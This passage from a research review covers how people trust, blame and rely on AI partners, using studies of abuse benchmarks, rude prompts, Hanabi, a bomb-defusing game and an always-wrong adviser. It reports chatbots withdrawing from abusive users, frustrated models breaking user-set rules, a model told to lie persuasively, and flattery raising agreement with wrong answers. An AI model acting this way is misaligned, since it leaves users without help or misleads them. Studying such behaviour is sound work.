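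| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6 | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 29 | 100 | 92 | 75 |

Counting only refusals would miss much of how chatbots respond to insults. Claude Fable 5 always offered further help but did task-related work in only 15% of its replies, about as rarely as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two may be almost equally unhelpful to someone who needs a bug fixed at once. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 usually objected to the abuse and kept working.

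None of the eight models showed hard disengagement in the first three turns, so frustration and a first insult were not enough to trigger it. It appeared in 4 of 384 replies to the fourth message and 62 of 384 replies to the fifth. In a smaller set of conversations, the user stayed frustrated for all five turns but made no personal insults. The assistant ended 1 of these 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones based on the same tasks. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the insults caused the difference. The researchers sent the fifth message even when the assistant had already said it was leaving, and in three of those four cases it did not repeat the refusal.

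Three AI judges labelled the replies. They matched human coders fairly well on hard disengagement and less well on soft withdrawal. They saw only the last message and the reply to it, so they could not tell whether an earlier reply had already solved the problem, which may have left little to do. They also did not check whether the work was correct. The scripts were fixed, so the abuse came even if the assistant had answered well. The benchmark therefore tests how models respond to abuse, but not how often users who encounter a real error lose access to help.

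The company that makes a model seems to affect its manner. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared 60 models in nine scenes where a user pushes them, and found that newer models held their position more often than older ones. How they did so, for example by naming the user's feelings, giving a warning or offering an alternative, varied by company. The two Claude models in the abuse benchmark fit this pattern, but the two OpenAI models do not. GPT-5.5 did task-related work in 79% of its final replies, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25%. A business that switches to a newer model from the same company may therefore find that it treats angry customers quite differently.

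Guey and colleagues studied only text, and a message announcing the end of a conversation does not by itself stop the user from typing, though some products can. Claude may end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also announced rules, effective 12 November 2026, on abuse of its models. They ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", as quoted in Shanklin's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). The rules do not cover ordinary frustration and pushback, so a user who swears once about a broken program should not be in breach.

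### Do rude prompts get worse answers?

A chatbot that keeps working might still give worse answers to an angry user. Researchers usually test this by asking the same exam questions in different tones, and their results conflict. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o. Its accuracy was 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference equal to two questions out of 50.

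A larger test in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference in scores between tones. The same model answered 570 questions ten times in each tone, averaging 89.04% with rude prompts and 88.63% with flattering ones. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs in the same tone.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared GPT, Gemini and Llama models on six subjects and found the opposite tendency. Very rude prompts produced lower accuracy than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but only a few of the differences were statistically significant. Rude prompts reduced accuracy in philosophy for GPT and Llama. In professional law, Llama scored 1.93 percentage points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. Gemini showed no significant effect in any subject.

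Older results are also inconsistent. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), which shares its main title with Dobariya and Kumar's separate work, describes a test where very rude prompts led to more wrong answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4, tested at eight levels from rudest to politest, was least accurate at level three (73.86%) and most accurate at level four (79.09%), with 75.82% at the politest level. Accuracy should have risen more steadily if politeness itself improved the answers. The exact wording of each prompt may have mattered as much as its tone.

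Exam scores also don't measure the clarity or depth of an answer. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 replies on eight qualities, including these two. The replies were to prompts written in three languages and at five levels of politeness. The effects of tone differed by language and model. Llama was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5% between tones, while GPT was more robust to hostile prompts.

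Together, these tests suggest that a rude tone usually changes accuracy by a few points at most, and not always in the same direction, so it is not a dependable way to get better answers. But the exam tests add rudeness to a fresh question, while someone who is angry after five failed attempts is continuing a conversation that already contains five wrong answers and perhaps five complaints. That history may affect the next reply more than a swear word does.

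### Replies that sound distressed

Repeated rejection can change how some models write. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) documents replies from Google's Gemma and Gemini models that read like distress. In one, Gemma wrote, "I am incredibly frustrated with myself for the repeated errors." In the replies to numerical questions that scored highest for frustration, one Gemma model used "struggling" and "breath" unusually often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same with "unacceptable" and "inexcusable". Such wording can take the place of the corrected answer the user wanted, though it does not establish that a model feels anything.

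*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found that rejecting a model's answers was enough to make its replies sound more frustrated in all three settings where the researchers used rejection. The model also broke rules more often. The researchers could partly predict this rule-breaking with *probes*, tools for detecting patterns such as frustration or desperation in a model's internal activity. They applied the probes to the reply just before each opportunity to misbehave. Rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, so frustrated-sounding replies are not a reliable sign that it has become less capable. The rule-breaking may matter more to users, who could receive an answer that looks successful but ignores a limit they set.

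The researchers also reduced the frustrated wording through *fine-tuning*, which means further training the model on selected examples. They used 6,000 of the model's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated in a calm tone, and 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a planted error. This cut the rise in frustration by 1.78 points on their rating scale. Two other methods reduced the frustrated wording about as much but made the model worse at correcting errors. A company that judges these methods only by how calm the replies sound could end up with a chatbot that fixes fewer of its mistakes.

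Training can also introduce this behaviour by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations, and found 6,575 of them for various behaviours. They define acting distressed under hostility or repeated rejection to include self-deprecation, giving up and lashing out at the user. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict a set's effect by reading it were right in only 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A shop that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own product information therefore has reason to test it on angry customer messages too, including ones that reject a correct answer.

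## Cooperative games that can be lost: what a failure state adds

When the Boost Bank chatbot failed a task, participants moved on to the next one, and their trust was high again once that one went well. A cooperative game may not offer that chance, because a person and their partner win or lose together, and a few bad moves can end the game for both.

In the cooperative games relevant here, each partner has information the other lacks, so neither can succeed alone. The games also have a failure state, a point at which both partners lose. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) turns one such video game, *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, into a test for AI models. One player sees a bomb but has no instructions, and the other has the manual but cannot see the bomb, so they have to talk to each other to solve the bomb's puzzles. The team loses if time runs out or if the player at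 the bomb makes three mistakes.

With a failure state, the harm an error does depends on how many came before it. In a game that is lost on the third mistake, the first may do little harm but leaves less room for the next, and the third wipes out everything the team did well. Both partners also learn immediately that they have failed, though they may not know whose mistake caused the loss. By contrast, a customer who was falsely promised a refund may not find out for weeks.

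### How a misread hint can end a game of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a pile in each colour in ascending order. The score is the sum of the top cards, so a perfect game is worth 25 points.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card earns one back. The hint can only point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. If someone plays a card that doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses the card and one of its three bomb tokens. The game ends when all three are gone.

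Suppose the red pile has reached 1, and Ana sees that Ben holds a red 4. The team will need it later, so she hints "red" to stop him from discarding it. Ben thinks she wants him to play it, and he does. Because the pile needs a 2, the team loses the red 4 and a bomb token. There are only two 4s in each colour, so if the other red 4 is lost too, the red pile can never rise above 3, and the best possible score drops from 25 to 23. Two more misplays end the game, even if the other four piles are going well.

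Ana's hint was true and Ben's guess was reasonable, but they had different ideas of what a colour hint meant. Experienced players avoid this by agreeing on conventions beforehand and going over their games afterwards. AI agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves also develop conventions, but these can be useless with anyone else. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired agents from separate training runs, and the teams scored barely more than zero. It also mentions that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so some players treat a game as lost long before it is lost under the rules.

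### Equal scores and a clear favourite

In 2021, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested how people get on with two kinds of AI partner in Hanabi. The first, SmartBot, follows written rules and, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), uses common human conventions. The second, Other-Play, learned the game through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn a higher score. Its designers trained it specifically to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

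Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, and the researchers varied the order. The study was single-blind, so participants did not know which agent they had. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer got another $50.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants strongly preferred SmartBot when they compared the agents after all six games. They trusted it more, found it more reliable and easier to understand, felt that it understood them better, and considered it the better player.

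Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of a perfect score, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Participants were split on which agent had made them work harder mentally. Their comments suggest that a low workload with Other-Play often meant a frustrated player had stopped trying to cooperate, so a questionnaire on workload alone could make the partnership look easy. After the agent had ignored several hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

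The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced also judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 less experienced players did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts may depend more on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner that follows unfamiliar conventions. In some versions of Other-Play, for instance, a colour hint means that the partner should discard the fifth card. A person who expects the hint to mean "play this" or "keep this" would need many games to learn this.

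When people answered a question about trust after each game, their answers did not differ significantly between the agents, so the gap in trust appeared only when they compared the agents directly. The researchers did not match the decks, which affect how many points a team can score, and 29 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in scores. They also analysed final scores without separating out the games that ended in three misplays. The study therefore shows how people react to an unpredictable partner in a game that can be lost, but not how they react to losing.

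A newer study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), added a human partner for comparison. Each of 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The study was designed to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, which general trust scales may miss.

None of these agents could hold a conversation. With a chatbot, Ben could ask whether to play the card or keep it, and a clear answer would prevent the misplay. The dislike of learned agents therefore may not apply to chatbots, which are also trained but can explain what they mean. People probably still want to be able to predict what a chatbot will do, even when the results are good. Someone writing a report might prefer a weaker chatbot that changes only what they ask to a stronger one that also rewrites other paragraphs without warning.

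### Working with a partner that has made mistakes

People who need a partner cannot simply stop using it when their trust falls. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a computer game in which they moved boxes out of a house with a simulated robot. One player could carry a light box, but heavy boxes needed two. Either one or two players could carry a medium box, but a person carrying one alone moved thirty times more slowly. The team had limited time and earned points for each box it delivered.

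All participants played the first game with a reliable robot. In the second game, the robot stayed reliable for half of them. For the others, it broke eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and went to get three out of order. The table gives the averages for each game.

| Measure | Robot stayed reliable | Robot became faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.15, then 4.02 | 4.15, then 1.44 |
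| Liking, from 1 to 5 | 4.10, then 4.27 | 4.42, then 2.27 |
| Seconds taken to answer the robot's call for help | 12.1, then 7.5 | 15.0, then 30.4 |
| Number of times the participant asked for help | 6.2, then 6.5 | 7.0, then 4.9 |
| Boxes carried together for each box carried alone | 1.11, then 1.02 | 1.18, then 0.83 |

Trust fell almost to the bottom of the scale, but behaviour changed much less. People took about twice as long to help the faulty robot, a statistically significant difference, but how often they asked for help or shared a load did not change significantly. Many more of them said they now started with the boxes they could carry alone. They could put off the heavy boxes, but they still depended on the robot to move them, even though they no longer trusted it.

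A chess experiment gave people more choice over how they depended on their partner. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) used a variant in which one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. The 21 participants, from a local chess club, decided which role to take on every turn. Their teammate was Maia, a chess program trained to play like a human, mistakes included. It played at the level of an intermediate club player, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

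Some players changed their approach after a single bad move. One traced the change to an early mistake that "lost me my knight", and from then on named the piece to limit the damage the AI could do. Two others also tried to restrict its options, and both came to suspect that it was playing badly on purpose. Another grew more confident as the AI's moves matched their own plans. On turns when players switched roles, the expected loss of position from their team's moves was about 29% larger than on other turns. Switching may have disrupted their thinking, or they may have switched when they were already unsure what to do.

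For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. On some questions, any teammate could buzz in and answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question, and also lost the team five points if it came before the question ended. A team could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

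One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI buzzed and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. The players immediately asked to mute it. In general, an AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team would mute it. The researchers estimated that muting helped eight of the nine teams, and that those teams gained 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have earned them. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a game of 20 questions.

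A muted AI could still advise the team on other questions, which players first answered by themselves. On these, their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7% after they saw two AI teammates' suggestions. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases, but this rate was 64.5% when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer. A team could thus refuse to let an AI answer for it and still benefit from its advice. But the teams could play without their AI teammates, and they lost matches to rivals, so the game had no failure state like Hanabi's.

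### Who gets the blame

A joint loss can leave people unsure who caused it. In *Who Is to Blame?*, Matsui and Koike (2021) gave players no way to tell. They had 319 people play a sound-guessing game with a virtual agent that looked like a human, a robot, a dog or an angel, or had no visible form. Player and agent each chose one of four possible sources for a sound, and the game ended if either was wrong. In fact, the game always ended in failure after three rounds, whatever the participant chose. The agent then announced, "Oh, you or I made a mistake."

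Participants blamed themselves more when their partner looked like an angel than when it looked like a robot. How much they blamed the agent, measured on a separate scale, did not differ significantly with its appearance. Trust was similar for all the agents before the game, but afterwards people trusted the dog more than the robot. Since everyone got the same result and nobody saw how the agent played, the differences must have come from its appearance. A company could therefore reduce the trust a chatbot loses when it fails by changing its picture, without making it more reliable. Gall and Stanton, in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, studied a similar effect with 31 people in an air-traffic game, varying how human the agent seemed and its military rank.

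People don't always hold the AI responsible. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so trust in the AI may have fallen somewhat too.

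Blame is even harder to assign when the result comes long after the decisions that led to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Every minute, the player divided five aircraft between the two. The game ended after seven minutes or when either side's aircraft carrier was destroyed, and players then saw their final score. They changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the bad result. They tended to blame one of the advisers and to revise decisions that had little to do with the failure. Someone who plans a project over several days with a chatbot could likewise discard good advice because a different decision went wrong.

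### The partner's play or the result?

Low trust after a loss is hard to interpret because the partner may have played badly, or people may think less of any partner they lose with. Psychologists call the second possibility *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly.

In the chess games, the teams won 13, drew 4 and lost only 4. On a scale from 0 to 6, trust in the AI averaged 3.36 after a win and 2.44 after a loss or draw, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Of the four ratings that Nargund and colleagues compared, only the sense of being a cohesive team was significantly higher after a win, at 2.82 against 1.94.

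Even a reliable difference would not have shown outcome bias, since winners may have trusted Maia more because it really had helped them more. Maia always played at the same level, while the participants ranged from beginners to strong club players and faced opponents close to their own level. Maia was therefore by far the best player in a beginner's game but the weakest in a strong player's game.

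Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, came closer to separating the two explanations by measuring trust after every decision. In each of 40 rounds, 75 people tried to recognise a picture they had seen before, received advice from an automated aid and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. When people had first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. After correct advice, the final result made no significant difference to trust.

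This suggests that people partly forgive an error that does no harm. But the final answer depended on whether the person followed the bad advice, so another possible explanation is that being misled lowers trust more than spotting an error does, regardless of the score.

A stronger test assigns success or failure at random. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, sent 82 people on a simulated military mission with a four-legged robot that guided them to a supply drop. The robot took the planned route across a bridge in training, but during the mission it turned off towards a riverbed, either silently or with the explanation that the river had dried up and this way was faster. Half of the participants then read on the screen that they had arrived two minutes early, while the others read that they had run into quicksand, arrived too late and failed.

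The robot had behaved in the same way up to that point, and trust did not differ significantly between those about to succeed and those about to fail. Afterwards, trust was 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who succeeded. People who had heard the explanation still trusted the robot 0.8 points more at the end, but the explanation did not reduce the effect of failing.

The failure in this experiment still came from the robot's choice, so a person who learns that the riverbed was full of quicksand has good reason to doubt the robot's judgement. When people can't see how well a partner played, a loss is useful evidence, and trusting the partner less may be good calibration. Lowering trust after a loss becomes a bias when people already know how the partner played, or know that the result was due to luck.

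An experiment could separate these by using the bomb game with a chatbot reading the manual. For half of the participants, the chatbot would give correct instructions throughout. For the other half, it would give two wrong ones, leaving the team one mistake short of losing. Once the team had solved every puzzle, a random draw in plain view would decide whether the bomb went off. This would create four groups:

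| Chatbot's play | The draw spares the team | The draw makes the team lose |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions correct | Good play, good result | Good play, bad result |
| Two instructions wrong | Poor play, good result | Poor play, bad result |

A difference between the rows would show the effect of the chatbot's play, and a difference between the columns would show the effect of the result. The researchers could also run a version in which the draw costs points but the game continues, to find out what the failure state adds. They should measure trust before and after the draw. They should also let participants choose between the same chatbot and a different partner for another game with money at stake, because people might blame the chatbot for a loss when they fill in a questionnaire and still choose it again.

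### What is known about conversational models

Much of this evidence comes from game-playing programs and scripted robots. There is little direct evidence on people who share a task with a conversational language model and can lose it together, and the nearest studies each lack part of that situation. The trivia agents used language models, but they offered answers and explanations without discussion, and a team could do without them. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), 24 people solved virtual-reality puzzles with an AI companion they could talk to. The companion reduced their workload, but they also played a version without it, so they did not need it to solve the puzzles.

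The bomb game has both open conversation and a failure state. Parekh and colleagues tested models from five families, with one model at the bomb and another reading the manual. No team of models defused even an entry-level bomb in real time, whereas nine out of ten pairs of people did. Speed was part of the difficulty, because the clock kept running while a model wrote its reply. But the models also struggled when they had a single puzzle and unlimited time to think. They described things that were not there, failed to notice when their partner gave them implausible information, lost track of what had happened and rarely recovered from a mistake. These results appeared in June 2026, and stronger models released since then may do better.

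These failures would also matter to a human partner. A person at the bomb who receives a confident instruction for the wrong puzzle cannot check it against the manual, and acting on it uses up one of three chances. But in these tests the models played with each other, so the results do not show how such failures change a person's trust. The bank and shopping experiments suggest that people would trust the chatbot less after noticing an error. They cannot show whether losing the whole game would lower trust further, or whether people would keep following its instructions because they had no other way to defuse the bomb.

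## An adviser that is always wrong: when errors do not reduce reliance

Someone who asks a chatbot about physics or tax may never learn that the answer was wrong, unlike a team that loses the bomb game. Jones and colleagues tested how this affects reliance by giving some people an AI assistant that was always wrong and varying whether they saw the right answers.

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that speeds up (forwards). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer and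 allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong in that conversation. Experiment 4 used questions that participants felt sure about, whether or not their answers were right.

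Experiment 1 had 123 participants, Experiment 2 had 128 and Experiment 3 had 420, all students at one US university. For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 386 US adults online, 263 of whom received advice. The table gives the percentage who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Saw the right answers? | Adviser right four times | Adviser right twice | Adviser never right |
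|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

### What feedback changed

Participants who saw the right answers learned from them. In the conversations of Experiment 3, 67% of these participants followed an assistant that had been right four times, and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times. Among those who did not see the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point difference was not statistically significant, so the assistant's record had no detectable effect on whether they followed it. Experiment 2 also found almost no difference, with 90% following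 the helpful assistant and 89% the unhelpful one.

The 67% is less reassuring than it looks because the assistant's fifth answer was wrong, and participants had on average been 95% confident in the correct answer they gave up. Feedback had given them good reason to trust the assistant, and they then trusted it when it was wrong. Most chatbots people use are closer to this assistant than to one that is always wrong, so feedback that usually confirms a chatbot's answers could leave people less prepared for an occasional error.

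Even without feedback, participants resisted some false answers. When the assistant disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations of Experiment 3, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But this resistance did not make them more cautious in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, people may sometimes need someone to confirm an error before they learn from it.

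### Why four errors led to both 61% and 21%

In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed an assistant after seeing it make four errors, but in Experiment 3 only 21% did. The main difference between the experiments was participants' confidence in their own answer to the fifth question, which averaged 21% in Experiment 1 and 95% in Experiment 3.

People who are unsure also change their answers more often by chance. Jones and colleagues estimated this rate with a simple formula, in which *c* is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

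chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Because someone with no idea would switch half the time and someone who was certain would never switch, the chance rate is about 40% in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 3. Switching with the always-wrong assistant exceeded chance by about 21 percentage points in Experiment 1 and 18 in Experiment 3, although only the Experiment 1 result was statistically significant. These differences from chance are much closer to each other than the raw percentages are.

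The 61% also includes some people who were right to switch, because the assistant's fifth answer in Experiment 1 was correct for about half of the participants, however accurate it had been before. There is more direct evidence of learning in an earlier stage of the same experiment, where the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose again in the fifth, when the topic changed to something they knew less about.

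However, confidence was not a reliable defence against bad advice. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A user who rejects a chatbot's advice only when they feel sure of their own answer will reject some good advice too.

### A simple model of learning from errors

A small calculation shows why feedback matters so much. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten of its answers, nine right and one wrong. Each answer that they can check adds one to the count:

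expected accuracy = (9 + right answers seen) / (10 + all checked answers)

If the user sees four errors, the accuracy they expect from the chatbot falls to 9/14, or about 64%. If the chatbot makes the same four errors but the user sees none of them, the expected accuracy stays at 9/10, or 90%, because the user has no reason to revise it.

*On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes this method of updating trust, with the belief represented as a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how likely each possible level of trustworthiness is. The curve is based on counts of successes and failures, which start at what a person expects and grow with new experience. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) also uses a Beta distribution to represent a person's trust in a robot, and updates it after each task.

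The result depends on how firmly the user held the original belief. If that belief counted as much as two observations, four visible errors would reduce the expected accuracy from 90% to 30%. If it counted as much as a hundred, they would reduce it only to 87%. People may also give errors more weight than successes. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) models trust in a threat detector and fits separate weights for successes and failures to each person. If the original belief counted as much as ten observations and each error counted twice, four errors would reduce the user's estimate to 9/18, or 50%.

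The model also helps explain why people might follow an assistant after watching it fail. A user who is completely undecided between two answers has a 50% chance of being right alone, so an adviser they still expect to be right 64% of the time seems worth following. A user who is 95% sure of their own answer has little reason to follow that adviser.

More worryingly, users might count an error as a success because the answer sounded right. Four such mistakes would raise the estimate to 13/14, or 93%. Jones and colleagues found no clear sign of this, since reliance on the always-wrong assistant did not rise steadily when people had no feedback. They did find that people can doubt an answer without trusting the assistant less, which the model does not account for.

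### One-line hints and human advisers

Some participants in Experiment 3 received a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation. In the fifth round, 17% of them switched to the assistant's answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so the assistant's arguments greatly increased its influence. A good record also made hints more influential, and its effect on switching did not differ significantly between the two formats. People may have learned whether the assistant's answers were useful without developing anything like a relationship with it.

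Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and participants saw the right answers after getting advice. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser supported the participant's first answer, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI was already more persuasive in the first conversation. When adviser and participant disagreed there, the AI persuaded 83% of people, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

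The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the topic and sometimes had to argue against their own first answer. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. The result shows that GPT-5 was more persuasive than a stranger with no special knowledge, but not that people trust AI more than they trust a doctor or an engineer.

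A good record helped the AI but had no significant effect on human advisers. The AI lost much of its influence when people saw it make mistakes, consistent with research on algorithm aversion, but at 55% it was still no less persuasive than the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. They also suggest that humans who were right but explained themselves poorly got little credit.

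The assistant persuaded participants more often when its first message complimented their reasoning. The researchers did not assign the compliments at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference. People who said they disliked effortful thinking were easier to persuade. Participants who said they had studied the subject gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the assistant.

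### Students, hard questions and nothing to lose

Most of these results come from undergraduates. Experiment 4 included older adults, but they all received feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without it comes only from students. The researchers deliberately chose questions that people often get wrong. In Experiment 1, participants initially answered only 49% correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing. People asking about their own work might notice more of a chatbot's errors.

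The conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and participants finished all five in one session. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months has many more chances to discover its weaknesses, but also more chances to get used to accepting its answers. Participants' pay did not depend on whether they were right. They might have argued harder, or ended the conversation sooner, if a mistake had cost them money.

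The assistant's errors were also unusual because it was arguing for wrong answers that the researchers had assigned, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually gives a wrong answer by accident. Some assigned answers were too difficult even for the model to defend. For example, it gave up in 54% of conversations where it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10 fills half the jar on day 5. Accidental errors may be easier to spot than deliberate ones, or harder if the chatbot presents them as confidently as its correct answers.

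Participants were also told not to look anything up. Outside an experiment, people can get ground-truth feedback by checking another source, but only if they decide to check.

### Who checks an answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, correct for three questions and wrong for the other three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot chose a species of mosquito, but the right answer was the Champawat tigress. Participants could check the answers using a button next to the chatbot that opened a Google search, or using any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

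Participants could use a search engine, but whether the chatbot was wrong had no significant effect on whether they checked its answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for every question, while 63 never opened one. Checking varied most between individuals. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot another question, but its reply may only repeat the original mistake.

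The link with trust is hard to interpret because Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, although they treated it as an attitude that people brought with them. Someone who had just found several errors might have reported low trust for that reason. Participants had also agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, and many others left the survey at that point. Those who stayed may check answers more or less often than most users.

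Participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to consult a non-AI page and less likely to accept the chatbot's answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. They were reacting to how hard the question seemed, which was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

Visiting more non-AI pages did not predict better accuracy. This is weak evidence that web searches don't help, because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. People who generally consulted other AI tools more often scored higher, but individuals did not score higher on the questions where they used those tools more. The difference may therefore reflect the kind of people who use several tools.

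Half of the participants used a friendly version of the chatbot that added emojis and greeted each question with "Amazing question!" They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral version, but their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower, and how often they checked did not differ significantly.

### What people say about their trust

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of chatbots. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss.

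These figures do not show how half of users react to an error they have seen, because some of the people whose trust was unchanged may never have noticed one. Only 68% of those who used language models were sure they had encountered a hallucination. Some participants lost trust because of the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. "Damn, now I have even less trust," wrote one, who had been using ChatGPT to summarise many texts. That person had presumably met errors before, but learned about the problem only from the survey.

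In the same survey, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% said they sometimes did, and 11% said they never did. A few people said they checked everything but also that they accepted summaries without question. They may not think a summary can be wrong, or they may have described what they believe they should do rather than what they do.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people expressed doubts about the always-wrong assistant but often followed its advice anyway. In Experiment 1, participants rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. In Experiment 2, even without feedback, people said that the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one, but they followed both about equally often.

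One reason for the gap is that a rating covers the assistant as a whole, while people follow or reject its advice case by case, as Raees and Papangelis note. Participants also had to imagine a real situation when giving the rating, and in a real situation they could consult someone else or look for better evidence. In the experiment, their only alternative was their own guess.

Trust is still somewhat related to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more were more likely to agree with it, but trust explained only about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who trusted it less used the underlying evidence more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Someone who distrusts a chatbot may therefore still accept its answer, but only after checking it.

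## Winning trust back after an error: apology, explanation and self-correction

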